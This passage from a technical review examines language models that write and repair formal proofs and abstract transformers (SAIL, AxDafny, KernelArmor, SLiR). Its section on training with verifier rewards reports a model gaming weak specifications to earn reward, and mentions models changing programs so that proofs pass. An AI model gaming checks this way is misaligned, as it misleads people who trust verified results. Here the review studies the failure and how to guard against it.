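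The models looked equal until they could revise their work, but part of the gap that then appeared had little to do with mathematical skill. Bad imports, often from old versions of Lean's library, accounted for 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. The Gemini models used up many of their rounds on these import errors.

### When a failed proof gets in the way

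Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, examined the parts of the repair prompt separately. They tested two small models on difficult miniF2F problems: Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained for Lean. Each model had four attempts per problem in each condition. The table gives the number of problems solved.

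| Added to the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The same, plus a notice of failure and the error message | 41 | 30 |
| The same, plus a notice of failure and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| All of these | 40 | 12 |
| The request, a notice of failure and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Both models' results fell by more than half when they were shown their own failed proof of a theorem, because they tended to copy it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced it exactly in 60.8% of its answers. A failed proof of a different theorem did not cause a comparable drop. Adding the correct error message recovered most of Qwen's loss but none of DeepSeek-Prover's. Most of Qwen's recovery came on problems where the failed proof used obsolete Lean 3 syntax, which an error message easily exposes.

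No kind of feedback clearly beat a plain retry, and over longer runs the repair loop did worse than fresh attempts. On 11 problems with up to 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of its repair runs, compared with an estimated 75.3% for fresh attempts. For Qwen the figures were 44.5% and 62.8%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few problems. Repair also used far more input, about 9,100 tokens per attempt for Qwen, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

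SAIL puts its best failed candidate in the next prompt. Li and Li's results show that the same practice can make a weak model repeat its mistake. The problem may be smaller for SAIL because it shows only candidates that have passed the syntax check, whereas many of Qwen's failed proofs were not valid Lean 4.

### Why a stronger model can gain more

How often a model needs feedback and how much it gains from it are separate quantities. If p is the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt, and r is the share of its failures that it then repairs, feedback raises its score by

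(1 − p) · r.

A stronger model has a higher p, which leaves less to repair, but it may also have a higher r. The three models below are hypothetical.

| Model | First attempt (p) | Failures repaired (r) | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| Strong | 40% | 60% | 76% | 36 points |
| Near the ceiling | 95% | 80% | 99% | 4 points |

The strong model needs feedback on fewer tasks than the weak one and gains four times as much from it. r is likely to rise with skill because diagnosing an error takes much the same understanding as writing the proof. An error message might show that a loop invariant does not hold after an iteration, but the model still has to work out whether the invariant is too strong, the program is wrong or a lemma is missing. A weak model can fix a missing bracket but then gets stuck, which fits GPT-OSS-120B's early halt.

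On DafnyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24 points from AxDafny's repair loop and GPT-5.5 gained 34. Both models repaired about three quarters of their failures, and Gemini gained less only because it started with fewer. Fresh attempts might also have fixed some of these failures, but Breen and colleagues did not test this. GPT-5's results in SAIL resemble the bottom row of the table for most operators, but not for GELU and ELU.

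How much error messages help, compared with fresh attempts, also depends on why a model fails. A fresh attempt may well avoid a random slip, but a model that always relies on a lemma that doesn't exist is likely to fail the same way on every attempt until it gets an error message about the lemma.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

Developers can also train a model on a verifier's verdicts so that it makes fewer mistakes before it gets any feedback. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs from specifications. The model wrote several answers for each task, and training made it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that the verifier accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

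Much of this gain came from exploiting weak specifications, which the model could satisfy without solving the intended problem. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, this time giving the model error messages between attempts. The second gain was smaller but more credible, with the share of verified programs rising from 9.7% to 31.1%.

A model trained on ProveSound's verdict alone could earn reward with sound but useless bounds, so the reward would also have to include precision. A model could also change the program to make the proof easier. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026), which trains models to repair Verus proofs, therefore counts a repair as safe only if a separate tool confirms that only proof code has changed. The first stage of training used just 461 example repairs, which is encouraging for languages with little existing code.

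### What carries over to transformers and kernels

Some of the skill should transfer directly to verifying kernels. A loop invariant serves the same purpose in a CUDA kernel as in a Dafny program, and the kernel studies used SMT solvers and Lean, as these benchmarks do. A model that has learned to trace a failed proof to a missing condition can use that ability in VerCors too.

Rare languages are a bigger obstacle. Breen and colleagues counted about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files, and ConstraintFlow is far more obscure than Dafny. In AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds and could then work on the proof. In Verus, which has less training data and a stricter syntax, these errors persisted through all 15 rounds. GPT-5 had the same trouble with ConstraintFlow.

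The benchmarks also contain little of the mathematics needed to verify transformers. VeriContest excludes problems with floating-point arithmetic because Verus doesn't support it, so a high score there doesn't show that a model can reason about rounding. Proving that a line stays below GELU requires reasoning about real numbers and curvature, which rarely come up in programs that search or sort. Mathematical benchmarks are closer to this kind of proof. The miniCTX sample includes theorems about derivatives, and Opus 4.7 proved 86% of the whole sample with feedback.

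The benchmark tasks closest to machine-learning code are the 603 that Bursuc and colleagues derived from NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers. At least one model solved 77.9% of them in Dafny and 55.8% of those available in Verus, but only 7.6% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low Lean score to a recently added feature that the tasks use. If they are right, the models found the same operations much harder in Lean mainly because the notation was new.

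Finally, a verifier can accept code that is slow or imprecise. Breen and colleagues also had AxDafny write programs for competition problems and ran the verified ones under the contest's time and memory limits. Among the verified solutions, 32 of 75 for easy problems and 6 of 52 for medium problems stayed within the limits. The specifications had not asked for efficiency, and a slow program is often easier to prove correct, just as a loose transformer is easier to prove sound.

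## The expert work saved and the expert work that remains

A model saves labour only if preparing its task and checking its answer take less time than doing the work by hand. Gu and colleagues claim that experts spend "weeks or even months" deriving transformers, proving them sound and implementing them efficiently, while SAIL finishes within hours. GPT-5's best DeepPoly runs took 9 seconds for ReLU, 210 for HardTanh, 297 for HardSigmoid, 408 for ReLU6 and 452 for HardSwish. Even the slowest of these took only about 1/300 of a 40-hour working week.

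### Hours against weeks

Gu and colleagues support their figure of weeks or months by citing a survey of verification algorithms and two papers that introduced verification methods, one of them α-CROWN. They did not time any experts. Inventing a method takes much more work than adding one operator to an existing domain. The soundness proof for DeepPoly's linear bounds on ReLU takes a few lines of algebra, and a specialist who knows the domain would probably not need weeks for HardSigmoid.

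The model's times leave out human work. ProveSound can check all five operators in the timing table. The table omits GELU and ELU, for which the researchers supplied 13 counterexamples to GPT-5 and checked soundness by hand. The five listed runs took 23 minutes in total, so an hour of expert checking would be longer than all of them combined.

The expert in the comparison also has to implement the transformer efficiently, while SAIL starts with a finished language, checker and compiler. A specialist could use the same tools without a language model, writing HardSigmoid's six cases in ConstraintFlow and checking them with ProveSound in about two seconds. Part of the saving therefore comes from ConstraintFlow and ProveSound.

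A fair trial would give the same operators to specialists who all have these tools, and give only half of them a model. It would count the time spent on prompts, failed runs and checking, and compare how many images the finished transformers certify. Suppose the model-specific parts of a system take F hours to build, a specialist needs w hours per operator without the model, and r hours of human work remain with it. The system then pays off after

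F / (w − r) operators.

If, hypothetically, F = 400 and r = 2, SAIL starts to save labour after 50 operators when w is 10 hours, but after about five when w is 80. Gu and colleagues list 17 operators in each of three domains, or 51 combinations. Whether SAIL has saved labour so far therefore depends mostly on w, which they did not measure.

### What the researchers supplied

In all three systems below, the model wrote the part that varies from task to task, and the researchers supplied the part that stays the same.

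| System | Supplied by the researchers | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | language, checker, compiler, prompt, default transformers, hand checks for curved functions | transformers |
| Browne and colleagues' system | two translators, 30 specification modules, brief advice on VerCors | kernels, annotations, Lean proofs |
| KernelArmor | about 20,600 lines of new code, library contracts, initial handbook | annotations |

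Browne and colleagues provide 30 specification modules that define what each PyTorch program should compute. They also prove in Lean that each imported program matches its module, which removes one possible source of error. Users must still trust the translator, because the proofs concern the Lean version of a CUDA kernel, and a translation error could make a proof apply to the wrong program. They must also trust the SMT solver cvc5, because the system accepts its answers without rebuilding its proofs in Lean.

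KernelArmor's new code lets VerCors handle features of fast kernels, such as the asynchronous copy, in which a thread starts moving data into fast memory and continues with other work. Reading the destination before the copy finishes is a bug, so Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a rule that withholds the permissions for both buffers until the thread waits for that particular copy to finish. If the rule had released the permissions after any wait, VerCors could have accepted unsafe kernels. A mistake in a rule like this can invalidate every proof that uses it, whereas a model's mistake in an annotation usually causes only one failed attempt.

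Machine time is short by comparison. Browne and colleagues' pipeline ran for about 14 hours with GPT-5.6 (76 minutes per fully verified kernel) and 9 hours with Opus 5 (25 minutes per kernel). KernelArmor's model fees were an estimated $3.58 per instance, or roughly $2,650 for all 740.

These fees don't include the work of reviewing the results. KernelArmor reported potential bugs in 582 instances, and someone must decide for each one whether the kernel should accept the input that triggers the bug. At ten minutes each, this would take 97 hours. An expert who no longer writes annotations may spend some of the saved time on these decisions.

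### Models that write the tools

Models have started to write some of the fixed parts too. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, was developed with Claude Code, and ProofWright's model wrote its own annotation guide. When a proof succeeds with a new strategy, KernelArmor adds the strategy to its handbook. Chatterjee and colleagues name the programming languages used for the 20,600 lines of new code but don't say who or what wrote them, so the figure measures the size of the job but not necessarily the human effort.

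A checker can automatically reject mistakes in a model-written transformer, but no further program does the same for a model-written checker, and testing can miss the checker's mistakes.

In TorchLean, George and colleagues offer a way to reduce this problem. An outside verifier searches for bounds and produces a certificate that records the bounds it used. Lean then checks the certificate against the network as defined in Lean. Lean should reject any faulty certificate caused by a bug in the verifier, so a language model could write the search code without anyone having to trust it. People would still have to trust Lean and the definitions of the operators, and make sure that the network defined in Lean is the one they deploy.

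That last condition is easy to miss because networks often pass through several file formats between training and verification, and each conversion can change how a program pads an image or orders its data. George and colleagues point out that a certificate for a network with the wrong padding is still valid. No soundness checker can detect this kind of mistake, because it has no information about which network the user meant to verify.

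### How reliable is the expert baseline?

Experts also make mistakes. Floating-point rounding made two early verifiers unsound, and George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that exploited numerical errors to refute robustness claims. SAIL's hand-written default for HardSwish is also unsound. Test suites can have errors too. KernelArmor exposed a bug that made one of the intended faults unreachable in a published collection of memory errors.

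The mathematical designs of established verifiers have a better record. *ConstraintFlow* (2024), which introduced the language, reports automatic soundness proofs for popular verifiers. Singh and colleagues later extended this approach in ProveSound, which has similar size limits, and proved that the checking procedure is sound with respect to the language's formal semantics. These results support the designs as written in ConstraintFlow, but not the verifiers' original code. GPT-5's GELU error, by contrast, was in the mathematics.

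An expert's derivation can also serve every later user. Once someone has put a good GELU rule into a widely used verifier, thousands of people can apply it without deriving anything, and each use is another chance to notice an error. Divided among that many users, a month of expert work is very little. A language model saves more work on a rare operator that no verifier supports yet, but a rule for such an operator will have fewer users to find its mistakes.

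However, hand-written rules are not always tight. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) compares α-CROWN's hand-written rules for GELU and tanh with lines that the paper's own tool, SLiR, finds automatically. On a tanh network, α-CROWN's initial lines certified 10 images and SLiR's certified 16. SLiR does not use a language model, so conventional automation is an alternative to SAIL, as is expert work.

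### Finding bounds without a language model

SLiR starts from the fact that any line becomes a sound upper bound if it is shifted up far enough. For an activation function f on an interval [l, u] and a chosen slope m, the smallest sufficient offset is

b = max over x in [l, u] of (f(x) − m·x).

The line m·x + b then lies on or above the function everywhere in the interval. Taking the minimum instead gives a line on or below the function. Either line is sound for any slope, so the tool can adjust the slope to certify more images without a new proof each time.

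For some functions, the maximum and minimum have simple formulas because they can occur only at the ends of the interval, at a bend, or where the function's slope equals m. For ELU with m = 0.5, the slope equals m at x = log 0.5, or about −0.693. On the interval [−2, −0.1], the smallest value of ELU(x) − 0.5x occurs there and is about −0.153, so the lower line is 0.5x − 0.153. At x = −1, ELU is −0.632, this line is at −0.653, and GPT-5's lower bound is −1.

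GELU has no such formula, so SLiR first encloses it between two chains of straight segments and shifts the line against those. To make the enclosure sound, SLiR needs a Lipschitz constant, a number that the function's steepness never exceeds. For GELU, 1.13 is enough. Finding this number takes some calculus, but far less than designing a transformer.

Kern and colleagues report that their approach needs 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. Lines of code are only a rough measure of labour, and experts also had to build the general shifting method. But the method removes most of the work of adding another function, which is the work Gu and colleagues want to automate.

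They also compared several tools on a GELU network for MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. One of the tools, SOL (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023), computes nearly optimal lines by sampling. An attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100 images, so a sound verifier could certify at most 92.

| Tool | Source of the GELU lines | Images certified | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, initial lines | hand-written rule | 64 | 6.7 |
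| α-CROWN, optimised | hand-written rule | 70 | 3,488 |
| LinSyn | search for each neuron | 72 | 1,345 |
| SOL | search for each neuron | 73 | – |
| SLiR, initial lines | shifting | 72 | 647 |
| SLiR, optimised | shifting | 75 | 5,794 |

The automatic tools certified more images, but α-CROWN's hand-written rule produced its initial result almost 100 times faster than SLiR. This speed is the main practical argument for a ready-made transformer, whoever writes it. SAIL's transformers are also fast because a verifier only has to evaluate a few formulas for each neuron.

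Kern and colleagues did not test SAIL's transformers, and Gu and colleagues used different networks and smaller pixel changes. The ELU results still suggest that SLiR does better. Its initial lines certified 62 of 100 MNIST images on a six-layer network with pixel changes of up to 8/255. GPT-5's ELU transformer certified 14% of the correctly classified images on a three-layer network, although the allowed changes were only about a sixth as large. Running both methods on the same network would show how much of this gap comes from the difference in networks.

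Older methods, such as Amurth's counterexample-guided search, synthesise whole transformers. USTAD is a 2025 system by Gomber, Banerjee and Gagandeep Singh (who also co-wrote the SAIL paper). According to Gu and colleagues, it produces sound linear transformers with adjustable parameters for a family of domains based on linear constraints. Gu and colleagues don't report testing SAIL against Amurth or USTAD, so their experiments can't show that a language model does better.

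The strongest argument for SAIL is its breadth. SLiR handles functions of a single input, while SAIL also produced rules for the product and the maximum of two neurons, and it works with intervals and DeepZ as well as DeepPoly. SLiR may be the better choice for an expert who needs a rule for a new activation function, but an expert designing a new abstract domain, or an operator with several inputs, has more reason to try a language model.

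### Were the transformers new?

Gu and colleagues say that no globally sound DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid existed in the literature, and no globally sound transformer of any kind for GELU or ELU. The second claim makes sense only if it is limited to transformers tight enough to be useful, because a transformer that always returns the set of all real numbers is sound for any operator.

For HardSigmoid, it is wrong even then, because ProveSound had already verified a DeepPoly transformer. Standard rules from 2019 were also enough to build one. With z = (x + 3)/6,

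HardSigmoid(x) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

A verifier with sound rules for ReLU and affine layers can bound this expression on any interval. On [−4, 4], DeepPoly's rules give the lines (7x + 20)/48 and (7x + 28)/48, which are 1/6 apart. The slanted lines in SAIL's example are 1/7 apart, so a dedicated design is only slightly tighter here.

The same kind of construction works for GELU. The tanh version consists of multiplications, additions and a tanh, so AutoLiRPA's step-by-step bounds cover it on every interval, though often loosely. α-CROWN also has a dedicated GELU rule, but Kern and colleagues don't say when the rule was added. LinSyn and SOL are weaker counterexamples to the claim, because they prove their linear bounds for one interval at a time.

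The claim is most plausible for ELU, which α-CROWN did not support in Kern and colleagues' tests. Their method gives sound linear bounds on ELU for every interval, but it appeared in June 2026, seven months after the SAIL preprint. However, ELU is easy to bound with chords and tangents, which an expert could quickly turn into a transformer. The lack of a published one may be due more to low demand than to difficulty.

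Gu and colleagues can fairly claim that GPT-5 wrote short rules for GELU and ELU whose linear bounds are sound on every interval. It is harder to establish whether GPT-5 worked these rules out or adapted something from its training data, since chords and tangents are standard tools in this field. A better test would use an operator invented after the model's training ended, and compare the model's transformer with one from SLiR and one from a specialist.
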